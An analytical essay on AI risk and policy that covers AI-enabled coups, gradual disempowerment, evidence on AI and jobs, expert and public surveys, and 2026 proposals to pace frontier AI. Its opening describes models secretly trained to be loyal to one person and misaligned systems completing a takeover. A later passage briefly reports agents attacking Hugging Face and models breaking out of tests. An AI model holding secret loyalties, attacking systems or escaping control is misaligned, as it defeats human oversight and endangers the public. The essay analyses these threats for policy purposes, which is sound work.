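*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes how AI could remove this obstacle. A head of state could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems that obey no one else. The head of an AI company could secretly train its models to be loyal to one person, and those models could pass that loyalty on to the military systems they help build. Or a few people could have sole access to a model so good at strategy, hacking and weapons design that nobody else could resist them.

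Replacing even a few of the people a plot depends on makes it more likely to succeed. Suppose a plot needs ten commanders, each of whom has a 30% chance of refusing, and one refusal is enough to stop it. If they decide independently, the chance that none refuses is 0.7<sup>10</sup>, or about 3%. If obedient machines replace seven of them, the chance rises to 0.7<sup>3</sup>, or about 34%. Real commanders watch one another before deciding, so the true figures would differ, but the plotters gain a lot well before machines have replaced every soldier.

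Such a coup is misuse, because the plotters intend the harm. It is also a structural harm, because an honest government may have automated its army for ordinary reasons and left its successor the means of a coup. This overlap complicates policy, because governments usually fear that too many people will have a dangerous capability and so consider restricting it to a few trusted organisations. Limiting a model to one company and one ministry may keep it from terrorists, but it also concentrates the capability in the hands of people who could use it for a coup.

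Making AI systems reliably obedient doesn't help prevent a coup either, since plotters want obedient systems. But the plotters can't be sure their systems will obey. A commenter in the online discussion of *AI-enabled coups* points out that they would have to trust AI systems to seize power for them, and could not easily use people to keep those systems in check. If the systems were misaligned, the plotters would have carried out most of an AI takeover on the systems' behalf.

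| Danger | Must AI replace most workers? | Must progress be fast? | Must AI disobey? | Who could end up in charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual disempowerment | Yes | No | No | Institutions that nobody steers |
| Accumulative collapse | No, though job losses contribute | No | No | Nobody |
| Polycrisis | Not at first | No | Only if it ends in a takeover | A small elite or AI systems |
| Control lost through disruption | No | No | No | Perhaps nobody |
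| AI-enabled coup | No, only the people a coup relies on | No, but speed helps | No | A small group |

### What has happened to jobs so far

So far there is little sign that AI has replaced workers on a large scale. In May 2026, Derek Thompson pointed to low unemployment and continued demand even for radiologists.

The number of layoffs that companies blame on AI would be a poor measure of its effect on jobs, because it could be too high or too low. A company with weak sales may blame AI for its layoffs because that sounds more modern. But if a firm hires ten graduates a year instead of twenty because of AI, it has laid nobody off, so the count would miss those lost jobs.

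The best-known research on entry-level jobs, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), looks for this second effect. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford used records from ADP, the largest American payroll company, to compare jobs that AI could do much of, such as programming and customer service, with jobs it could hardly do. Since late 2022, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by 13% in the most exposed jobs relative to the least exposed, even after allowing for shocks that hit whole firms. Older workers in the same jobs saw no such decline. The losses were concentrated where people used AI to automate tasks rather than to assist with them.

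This is suggestive, but the decline began soon after ChatGPT appeared, when few companies had reorganised around it. Interest rates had also just risen sharply, and technology firms were cutting back after overhiring during the pandemic. The Stanford researchers found a similar pattern when they excluded technology firms, which weakens those explanations but doesn't rule them out.

By contrast, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found little average effect on pay or hours in Denmark. They linked surveys of 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records. Although chatbots had spread widely, the researchers could rule out average effects larger than 2% on earnings or hours. Their data ended in 2024, before capable agents were common, and an average can hide losses among young workers. Danish firms may also have used AI differently than firms elsewhere.

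Together these findings suggest that AI has not rapidly replaced workers so far. They give some support to a narrower structural harm, in which firms stop training beginners because each can save money by leaving the training to others. They are very limited evidence about gradual disempowerment, which concerns a stage that no country has reached. Low unemployment shows that employers still need people, so it can't show what would happen to people's political influence if employers didn't.

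### Can anyone test these stories?

That last point invites an obvious complaint. If supporters can answer every reassuring statistic with "not yet", nothing could ever prove them wrong.

Kasirzadeh considers the related objection that accumulative risk is too complex to track or predict. She replies that the complexity is realistic and calls for monitoring and computer simulations of how disruptions spread. I think this reply is incomplete, because monitoring needs a threshold and she leaves open how to set one. Until somebody says how much distrust or how many cyberattacks would count as dangerous, each new disruption can look like a step towards collapse, even if society recovers from it.

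Gradual disempowerment is easier to specify. Chin's earlier work on catastrophic risks describes one version as a chain of events in which AI becomes more capable, firms use it widely, people lose their paid work, and they can no longer afford to live. Each step can fail separately. For example, unemployed people could still afford to live if they had another source of income. Kulveit and colleagues also propose measures such as labour's share of national income and the fraction of major company decisions that AI systems make. None is conclusive. For example, official measures of labour's share in American business began drifting down around 2000, long before chatbots, so a further fall would not by itself show that AI was responsible.

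Whether governments serve people less when they need them less is harder to test. Oil states are the closest thing to an experiment, and the evidence from them is mixed. The political scientist Michael Ross has argued that oil wealth helps autocrats stay in power. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over many decades and found no general tendency for oil and minerals to make them less democratic. Norway was a strong democracy before it found oil and remained one. So a government that no longer depends on its citizens' taxes doesn't automatically abandon them, and what it was like beforehand probably matters a great deal.

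*Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the related objection that the theory assumes institutions serve people well enough today for mistakes to get corrected, and that any proposed remedy depends on whether this is true. Gebru and others who start from present injustice would doubt it. If a city already ignores its poorest residents, keeping human officials in charge will not protect them. The policies of those who worry about gradual disempowerment and those who start from present injustice depend on each other more than either group tends to admit.

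### Would people let it happen?

The economist Tyler Cowen was "very far from convinced". In Marginal Revolution's *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025), he asked when humans had ever been in control. He also pointed out that any one person is already helpless against a society united against them, but societies hardly ever unite against anyone except criminals, because people don't collude. American and Chinese AI systems seem unlikely to collude either. Cowen expects widespread ownership of AI and lasting checks and balances.

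This argument works well against a conspiracy of machines, but Kulveit and colleagues don't predict one. Competition protects a lone worker because employers bid for the worker's labour. It did not protect horses, whose number in the United States fell from more than 20 million around 1915 to about 3 million by 1960 without any collusion among the makers of cars and tractors. People do have advantages that horses lacked, since they vote, own property and can see what is coming.

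Davidson builds on those advantages in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. If AI does all the work, the income goes to the people who own it. They can have AI invest on their behalf, and governments can tax the proceeds. Davidson therefore thinks that in the convincing versions of the story, either the AI is misaligned or most people lose power to a small number of other people. He guesses that scenarios where everybody loses power to well-aligned AI are about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

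One reply is that people can own something in name without controlling it. Britain's tax office is still called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but the king doesn't decide how to spend the money. A president or chief executive who approves whatever the AI systems recommend could end up in a similar position. The example also has a lesson for the other side, because English kings noticed they were losing power, and Charles I fought a civil war over it and was beheaded.

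Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, bases his main objection on this kind of conflict. He accuses Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues of technological determinism, the belief that technology develops by its own logic and society merely adapts. He argues that harms in their scenarios reinforce one another while nobody organises effective resistance, whereas real people form movements, pass laws and refuse to buy things. He expects some of the worst upheaval to come before very advanced AI exists, as people react to the prospect of it, and calls this a "social singularity".

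Jedlička's charge is a little unfair. Kasirzadeh describes citizens resisting surveillance and their governments responding with more of it, and Kulveit and colleagues devote a section to why attempts at correction might backfire. But Jedlička is right that neither explains why resistance should keep failing for decades. The alternative he describes, a violent struggle over AI, could also do great harm, even if people won it.

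If the danger develops slowly, it may also be better to wait. Davidson argues that people will understand gradual disempowerment much better once it begins, and will have AI to help them respond, whereas a coup or a sudden takeover might leave no time. This seems right for the details of policy but less convincing for protecting basic political rights, because each step of disempowerment makes the next correction harder. For example, workers who can bring a country to a halt by striking have more bargaining power than people who live on a government payment.

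Whether everyone loses power or a few thousand people keep it makes little practical difference to most people, but it does affect the choice of remedy. If a few people remain in charge, the law has to restrain them, but if nobody is in charge, someone has to bring the institutions back under human control.

### Is AI the root of the problem?

Robin Hanson, who doubts that one AI project could overpower the world, is also sceptical about structural harms. In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (Quillette, 2023), he accepts that AI might worsen surveillance, pollution and inequality, but says it might equally help the people trying to solve them. "AI just doesn't seem to be the fundamental problem here," he writes. He takes the same view of the fear that endless change will lead civilisation somewhere nobody wants to go.

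His own analysis of income is less reassuring. He divides the world into AI systems, the people who own them or own what they need, and everyone else. As AI becomes more valuable, the first two groups gain relative to everyone else, which includes almost everyone alive today. If the change came suddenly, he says, most people might starve without enough charity.

Hanson proposes insurance that pays out only if robots suddenly take most jobs, funded by a worldwide portfolio of the assets that would then rise sharply in value. He prefers this to a basic income paid from local taxes on AI, because AI activity might be very unevenly spread. This concern is serious because if systems running in Texas replaced call-centre workers in Manila, for example, the Philippine government would have little AI activity to tax. But the insurance would work only if courts could force the world's richest asset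 owners to pay when almost everyone else had lost their income.

Hanson is right that AI did not create monopolies, racism or secret police, but a law can be useful without addressing the root of a problem. Drink-driving laws save lives even though cars did not create drunkenness. For discrimination and monopoly, Hanson's point is a good reason to enforce general laws instead of writing a separate one for every harm that involves AI. The point is weaker against gradual disempowerment, because earlier technologies threatened to remove the need for human labour only in particular trades.

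### Policies that can pull against each other

Competition law is the obvious response to concentrated power. Authorities can block mergers between AI developers, or stop a company that rents out computing power from denying it to rivals. Having several strong developers also makes it harder for one group to gain exclusive access to the best models. But competition also pushes firms to hand decisions to AI. The bank that dropped human approval of large transfers did so because of a rival, and more rivals would have increased the pressure. Competition law therefore works best alongside minimum rules that bind every firm in a market, though critics suspect that such rules favour the largest firms.

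The evidence on labour so far best supports helping people at the start of their careers. Firms train too few beginners even without AI, because the firm pays for the training and a competitor may benefit by hiring the person three years later. Subsidised apprenticeships would address this, and would be worth having even if the decline in entry-level work turned out to have a cause other than AI. A ban on replacing workers would be much harder to justify while there is so little sign of mass replacement. Kulveit and colleagues themselves call limits on AI's influence mostly stopgaps, because firms will look for ways around them and countries that adopt them alone may fall behind.

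Employers pay payroll tax on a clerk but not on the software that replaces the clerk, so taxes currently favour machines in this respect. Removing that difference would make sense however far AI advances. Kulveit and colleagues would go further, with progressive taxes on AI revenue to support people and subsidise human participation in important fields. But that support could create the dependence they warn about, because a government can cut it. Alaska pays every resident a yearly dividend from its oil fund, and in 2016 the governor cut it by about half to help balance the budget. Residents could at least vote in the next election, which is why the right to vote matters more than the size of the payment.

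Limits on what the state may do with AI have the broadest support because they don't depend on any forecast about jobs. A law could require a named official to approve each arrest or decision to cut off someone's benefits, with enough time to check it. Robodebt showed the harm that can follow when software raises debts that no official has examined. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar propose that military AI systems refuse illegal orders and that independent experts check models for secret loyalties. More than one branch of government should also have access to the most capable systems. Otherwise, a court or parliament could have to oversee a president who has far better AI advisers.

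Large-scale redistribution is harder to time, because AI may never replace workers on a mass scale. A legislature could pass a tax now that takes effect only if wages fall below a set share of national income, much as Hanson's insurance would pay only if robots took most jobs. If it waits until wages have fallen that far, the owners of AI will have more money to spend on defeating the tax.

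## How experts and the public rank the risks, and whether one fear crowds out another

Governments have limited time to pass new laws, so they have to decide which of these dangers to deal with first. They can ask experts for advice, but specialists in bioweapons and specialists in unemployment rarely measure harm the same way.

In late 2025 a team led by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) tried to measure the risks on a common scale. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries using the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read the group's results and one another's reasons, and can then revise their answers. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds.

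Panel members needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI risk and governance. The team invited 826 people from its own database or on a colleague's suggestion, and 20% of them completed the survey. It also recruited through its professional networks and let people nominate themselves. The team acknowledges that experts who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may worry about it more than those who don't. Most of the panel came from Europe or North America, and only nine members worked for frontier AI companies.

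The panel judged 24 risks, including discrimination, loss of privacy, fraud, weapons, unemployment, environmental harm and AI systems that pursue their own goals. Each expert rated only the risks they knew about. 163 people had the expertise to judge the dangers of AI systems that nobody can explain, but only 34 could judge environmental harm.

For each risk, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely they thought each level was within five years. They did this once assuming "business as usual", where governments and organisations add no new measures against AI risks, and once assuming "pragmatic mitigations", where they make cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks.

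With business as usual, the panel's average estimate of the probability of catastrophe was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. With pragmatic mitigations, it was still above 10% for five: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and power centralisation. It did not fall below 5% for any risk.

These five risks had the highest average severity under business as usual:

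| Risk | Kind of risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance of catastrophe, pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | Misuse, misalignment or accident | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics (races that lead to unsafe releases) | Structural | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | Misuse | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
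| Power centralisation | Structural | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | Mostly accident | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5% to 10% |

None of these five requires AI to replace most workers. Takeover isn't listed separately among the 24 risks, but it could fall under dangerous capabilities, which include deception and self-copying, or under AI systems that pursue their own goals. The five-year horizon also leaves out most of what people fear from gradual disempowerment.

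The experts also thought that, for nearly every risk, users and the general public were the most vulnerable, and that the developers of general-purpose AI and the bodies that govern it were the most responsible for addressing the risk. A government therefore doesn't have to settle the ranking before it decides whose conduct to regulate.

### A million deaths or $100 billion

The headline result depends heavily on what counts as a catastrophe. The scale covers ten kinds of harm, and its top level includes more than a million deaths, a financial loss of at least $100 billion, the global collapse of democracy and a total surveillance state.

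A million deaths and a $100 billion loss are very different amounts of harm. American regulators typically value preventing one death at more than $10 million. By that measure, a million deaths are a loss of over $10 trillion, a hundred times the financial threshold. A $100 billion loss is labelled "economic collapse" on the scale, but that is less than a thousandth of what the world produces in a year.

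One panellist thought that even with pragmatic mitigations, it would be hard to keep the cost of AI discrimination below $20 billion a year. If losses add up over the five years, that would reach $100 billion and count as a catastrophe, like a pandemic that killed a million people. Human extinction would get the same score, because the scale has no higher level. A 20% chance of a $100 billion loss therefore adds as much to a risk's average severity as a 20% chance of human extinction.

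Only 0.05 points separate the first risk from the fifth, a gap that an expert panel could close by moving five of its 100 points up one level. Ranking by the chance of catastrophe instead would change the order. AI systems that pursue their own goals missed the top five, although their chance of causing a catastrophe under business as usual was about 17%, well above the chance for false information.

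Saeri and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest that lasting authoritarian rule might belong closer to 100 million deaths than to one million on their scale. They had already raised the financial threshold from $10 billion because some existing damage exceeded that. Putting 24 risks on a single scale requires awkward comparisons, but readers can at least see the ones made here.

The averages also hide disagreement. If half the experts put the chance that a risk leads to catastrophe at 2% and half put it at 32%, the average is 17%, an estimate none of them gave. The panel disagreed most about the likelihood of the worst outcomes. On misalignment, some members expected serious cyberattacks by AI systems, while others doubted that current systems could have goals of their own.

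MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the study, argues that most established frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable. The study supports this with American dam safety guidelines. Engineers can estimate how many people a particular dam failure would drown, but the Delphi panel had much less evidence to work from. Its members were specialists in AI risk, and the team cites research showing that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than people with good forecasting records do.

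The study is good evidence that experts expect large losses from many different risks, but it does little to help choose between two risks with similar scores. It also doesn't show which laws would help, because the experts did not assess particular measures and may have understood "pragmatic mitigations" to mean quite different ones.

Even the same panel ranked the risks differently by concern than by severity. Each expert could choose up to three risks that concerned them most, including risks outside their expertise. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, but only 27% chose them. Overreliance on AI came eighth, although it was twentieth by severity.

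### Why only 3% of researchers named extinction

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports another survey, in which only about 3% of AI researchers named existential risk as their greatest worry. In the summer of 2024, the team, based at University College London, invited nearly 100,000 researchers who had recently published AI papers, and analysed 4,260 responses. *Nature* reported the result in April 2026.

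Researchers answered one question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", in their own words, and the team sorted 3,718 answers into categories. Malicious use was the most common worry (10.6%), followed by misuse in the sense of incorrect or inappropriate use (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%). Existential risk accounted for 3.4%.

This doesn't contradict the Delphi study, because asking people for their greatest worry doesn't measure how likely they think a catastrophe is. A researcher who thinks there is a 5% chance that AI will kill everyone and a 95% chance that it will help criminals commit more fraud might well name fraud. If every researcher agreed with her, none would name extinction, even though they all gave it a 5% chance.

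The Delphi panel also estimated the chance of many kinds of catastrophe, most of them far short of extinction. Its members specialised in AI risk, whereas the London survey went to anyone who had recently helped write an AI paper. The two surveys were more than a year apart.

The 3% figure is also weaker evidence that researchers dismiss the risk than it first appears, because the answers were so scattered. Privacy had 4.0%, concentration of power 3.9% and inequality 3.8%, and those shares don't show that researchers think the problems are imaginary. Another 4.0% worried about alignment and control, which the team counted separately. Because an answer could belong to both categories, the two together make up between 4.0% and 7.4% of answers, and the higher figure would put them slightly ahead of jobs. In RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, the main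 coder acknowledges that subjective judgement shaped the categories.

O'Donovan and colleagues see their result as a corrective to the attention extinction gets and a sign that researchers regard AI as a normal technology. The first point is fair, but the second goes further than the evidence, since 51% of respondents agreed that artificial general intelligence was inevitable. Those who agreed were also more likely to worry about existential risk or alignment (5% against 1%).

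Surveys can also push people towards naming extinction as a risk. In 2023 another team asked 2,778 AI researchers for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, and the median answer was 5%. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes Tim van Erven, a participant who regretted taking part because the survey didn't specify how extinction would happen. Researchers can give a probability when asked for one even if they have never thought about the subject, while people who take extinction seriously may not mention it if they can name only one worry.

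### What the public wants governments to address

Recent American polls show much more concern about jobs and privacy than excitement about AI. In a Fox News poll that Balara (2026) reported in April, 63% of voters said AI hurt privacy and 56% said it hurt job creation. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that seven in ten Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. Young people's views of AI have worsened especially quickly. According to Gallup (2026), 47% of adults under 30 think AI does more harm than good, up from 36% a year earlier.

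Most Americans want more regulation of AI. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* (2026), a survey of 1,330 adults in February and March, found that 65% said the government had done too little to regulate AI, including 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans. By August, Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) found that 59% wanted strict regulation, while 25% preferred minimal rules to promote innovation. About three quarters also wanted employers, companies and schools to say when AI was evaluating people or making decisions about them.

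The options a poll offers can change which risk seems to matter most. In a poll that also covered data centres, described in RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence*, 29% chose higher electricity costs as their biggest concern, 24% chose blackouts and 21% chose job loss. Without the electricity options, job loss might have ranked first.

When British people chose from a list of possible harms in 2023, their top three were disinformation, the use of their data without consent, and cybercrime. Their fourth was worse customer service. Researchers given a similar list by O'Donovan and colleagues chose the same top three.

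These polls suggest that public support for regulation would continue even if people stopped believing in takeover. Support might weaken if AI turned out to replace few workers, because fear for jobs is one of the most common reasons people give for disliking AI. Demands for privacy and disclosure don't depend on job losses. A job applicant can want to know that software rejected her even if the company hasn't replaced any workers with AI.

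People can also want regulation without trusting it. CBS News found in May that most Americans doubted government policy would ensure that AI is used appropriately.

### The case that extinction talk is a distraction

In May 2023 leading AI scientists and executives signed a statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Critics soon objected that such warnings could do harm.

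In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, published in the magazine Noema, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues argued that if politicians, scientists and journalists all turn to extinction, they will have less time to address surveillance, biased decisions and the effects of AI on workers. They reasoned that governments can pass only so many laws each year, researchers can study only so many problems, and funders must choose among them. People also take cues from one another about what deserves attention.

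The rules themselves may also conflict. Richards and colleagues give the example of limits on releasing open models, which might help prevent a rogue AI system but could make it harder to keep AI transparent or prevent monopolies. They object to making extinction risk a global priority, but they don't want all research on it to stop, and they think some of that research could help with present problems.

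AlgorithmWatch, a European group that investigates automated decisions, makes a similar case with more emphasis on money and influence. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) note that the foundation Open Philanthropy had directed $336 million to AI safety research. They argue that longtermists multiply even a small chance of extinction by a vast number of future lives, so no present harm can outweigh it. They also suspect that this focus suits AI companies.

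Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) also starts from the premise that resources are limited, but its main claim is about priorities. It accepts that superintelligent AI could be extremely dangerous and says that researchers and policymakers should spend most of their time on more urgent harms. Someone could agree with this even if talk of extinction had never drawn attention away from those harms.

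Part of that argument is now out of date. In July 2025 Brookings saw no evidence that AI agents were close to matching even an ordinary human technician at AI research. OpenAI's agents now complete some research tasks that would take a skilled person days. The danger therefore looks less distant, but governments' time and money are still limited.

### Three experiments with headlines

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested whether one fear displaces another. The experiments involved 10,800 people and ran in the first half of 2024. Hoes and Gilardi registered their hypotheses in advance, so they couldn't choose them to fit the results.

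The first experiment had 3,000 American participants, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in style would not affect the results.

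Participants in the first experiment then rated whether AI could cause various harms. Those in the second instead rated how likely the harms were within ten years and how much the harms would matter, and those in the third gave all three ratings. In the first and third experiments, the extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's capacity to cause existential harm by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale.

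If extinction talk distracts people, the same headlines should have lowered their ratings of immediate harms. These were the changes compared with the control group:

| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capacity to cause them | First | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| AI's capacity to cause them | Third | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
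| AI's capacity to cause them | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | Second | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact if they happened | Second | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact if they happened | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A low p-value means that chance alone would rarely produce a difference this large. The adjustment matters because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses. With the usual threshold of 0.05, they could expect three or four apparently significant results even if the headlines had no effect.

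Only one of the seven changes supports the distraction claim, but it narrowly missed that threshold and did not recur in the larger third experiment. The only clear effect on immediate harms was in the opposite direction. People in the first experiment rated AI as more capable of causing these harms after reading about extinction. This would be expected if worrying about one AI risk made people more receptive to worries about others, as *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues. But this effect also weakened in the third experiment, so the evidence that one worry reinforces another is weak too.

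Participants could rate both worries a nine, but a government with one free week in its legislative calendar has to choose between them. The control group had also lived through a year of news about AI and extinction before the first experiment began, so the experiments measured the effect of five more headlines rather than the whole debate.

The LessWrong post's statement that the distraction claim "simply is not true" goes too far. Hoes was more careful, telling the University of Zurich (2025) that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" reduce attention to present ones.

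### Laws, grants and news coverage

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) also notes that the experiments don't show what happens to institutions' agendas, funding and regulatory attention. Evidence on these is patchier, and much of it comes from just after the extinction statement, when any crowding out should have been easiest to see.

Extinction risk did take up much of at least one important meeting, the AI Safety Summit that Britain held in November 2023. Three of its four discussions of risk covered misuse of frontier AI, unpredictable advances in it or loss of control over it. The fourth covered harms to society, such as unfairness and threats to democracy, which the British government said other forums were already working on. But Brookings notes that policymakers had moved away from existential risk by the Paris summit of February 2025.

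American lawmakers spread their attention more widely. Loi and colleagues worry that a fellowship funded by Open Philanthropy placed an adviser with Senator Martin Heinrich, who later became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI policy. The placement shows access to power, but extinction does not seem to have dominated the senators' programme. Of the nine forums they held in late 2023, one was about doomsday scenarios, while others covered work, elections, privacy and copyright. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 also dealt with discrimination, fraud, privacy and lost jobs.

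Funding for work on present harms also continued. The Ford Foundation gave the Distributed AI Research Institute, which Timnit Gebru founded, $1 million over three years in 2021 and another $1.1 million over two years in August 2023. That November, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on AI and the public interest. Foundations plan grants well in advance, so these decisions may partly predate the surge of interest in extinction risk. And Open Philanthropy's money displaced other work only if some of it would otherwise have funded that work, which is doubtful for a foundation so concerned with catastrophic risk.

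Researchers' time may be a better place to look for displacement, because someone who spends four years on a doctorate about misaligned superintelligence can't spend them studying biased hiring software. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) argues that the main frameworks for AI risk emphasise alignment, robustness and security, and neglect harms that people experience directly, such as lost skills and emotional dependence. This is evidence of neglect, but fear of extinction may not be the cause. Robustness and security also matter for ordinary accidents and cyberattacks, and engineers may prefer problems they can solve with code.

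News coverage is just as easy to misread. Hoes and Gilardi cite research that found alarming coverage of AI often has existential themes, but that doesn't show whether those stories replaced others. Suppose a newspaper publishes 60 articles a year about AI's present harms. If it adds 40 about extinction, they make up 40% of its AI coverage and displace nothing. If it instead keeps the total at 60 and 24 are about extinction, the share is still 40%, but readers get 24 fewer articles about present harms.

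The same test would work for parliaments and funders. A researcher could count the hearings, grants and articles on present harms before and after the spring of 2023, then check whether the counts fell below their earlier trends. If they did, the critics would have a much stronger case than the headline experiments suggest.

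## Which risks campaigns and laws actually cite

The best-known appeals for AI regulation warn that people could lose control of AI. Most AI laws passed by American states deal with other harms, such as faked sexual images and biased hiring software. Mass unemployment, one of the public's main worries, gets little attention in either.

### From one sentence to a ban

The May 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI was a single 22-word sentence. It named a harm but no cause, date or specific remedy, so people who feared engineered viruses and people who feared rogue machines could both sign it. It did not depend on AI replacing workers or on how fast AI improved.

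In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a more specific appeal. Its signers, who included Geoffrey Hinton, Steve Bannon and Prince Harry, called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms everyone at essentially all mental tasks. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be safe and controllable and the public strongly supported building it.

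The signers' list of concerns began with people becoming economically obsolete and losing power, and ended with extinction. Of the major appeals, this one comes closest to resting on rapid human replacement. But the signers were warning about something companies hoped to build within a decade. Someone who expected superintelligence in 2060 could support the same ban, though with less urgency.

### Employees ask for a brake

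Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes three disclosures that came before the next big appeal. In April, Anthropic revealed that its unreleased Claude Mythos model had found security flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades. In June, Anthropic called for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development and disclosed that Claude now wrote more than 80% of its internal code. On 21 July, OpenAI revealed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face.

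A week later, employees of the leading AI companies published the open letter "Pacing the Frontier", which Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reprints with 1,224 signers. The signers wrote that companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outpace people's ability to understand or control the results. Competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, so they asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for setting the pace of AI development. Such a tool might let American and Chinese inspectors check that neither country was secretly training a more powerful model.

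The tools would be for use if a slowdown ever became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The signers did not ask anyone to slow down yet. An early count put them at 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's AI staff. Some employees who did not sign may not have heard of the letter before it appeared.

Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, complained that the letter played down the danger. He argued that outsiders would read "emerging risks" as models that sometimes break out of a test, while many signers had the end of humanity in mind. Mowshowitz agreed that the phrase was deliberately ambiguous but defended it as necessary to get so many signatures. That ambiguity makes it hard to say which scenario the letter rests on. Its whole concern is that automated research could suddenly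 accelerate AI, so its argument depends on the speed of progress but not on job losses.

In early September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI, where he had worked before, of "gambling with our lives" in a race to self-improving superintelligence. He wrote that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, backed him and put the chance that AI would kill all humans within the next decade above 10%, according to Futrelle (2026), in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*.

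News reports conflated the two claims, but Coxon's deadline is around 2030 and Hubinger's is 2036. Hubinger's estimate could be right even if Coxon's colleagues are several years too early.

### November: two sets of limits and a lawsuit

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued in June that AI was moving too fast for political institutions. In Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compared lawmakers to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. On 30 November he proposed what a law should contain. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, lists five elements:

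- risk assessments;
- testing and auditing;
- outside evaluators who work inside the companies;
- speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement;
- control over the pace of frontier AI as a whole.

The harms Amodei discusses are cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. Only the last two elements address how fast models improve, since a company can assess and test its models however slowly they improve. He rejects a halt to AI development as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

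On the same day, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on how far AI may surpass people. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* gives human control as the reason both to keep building AI and to limit it. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved, but a company would have to show adequate safeguards before exceeding each one.

Their reasoning does not require misalignment. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes them as writing that even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond human control if it were far enough beyond human understanding. This risk is closer to gradual disempowerment than to the usual takeover scenario.

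The proposal would measure progress by perplexity, which reflects how badly a model predicts text. A model that typically gives the correct next word a one-in-eight chance has a perplexity of 8, and better models score lower. But Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the proposal doesn't specify the first limit, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

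Public Citizen, a consumer group, and three other nonprofits had already gone much further. On 12 November they sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco, seeking to block further development of the most advanced models, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026).

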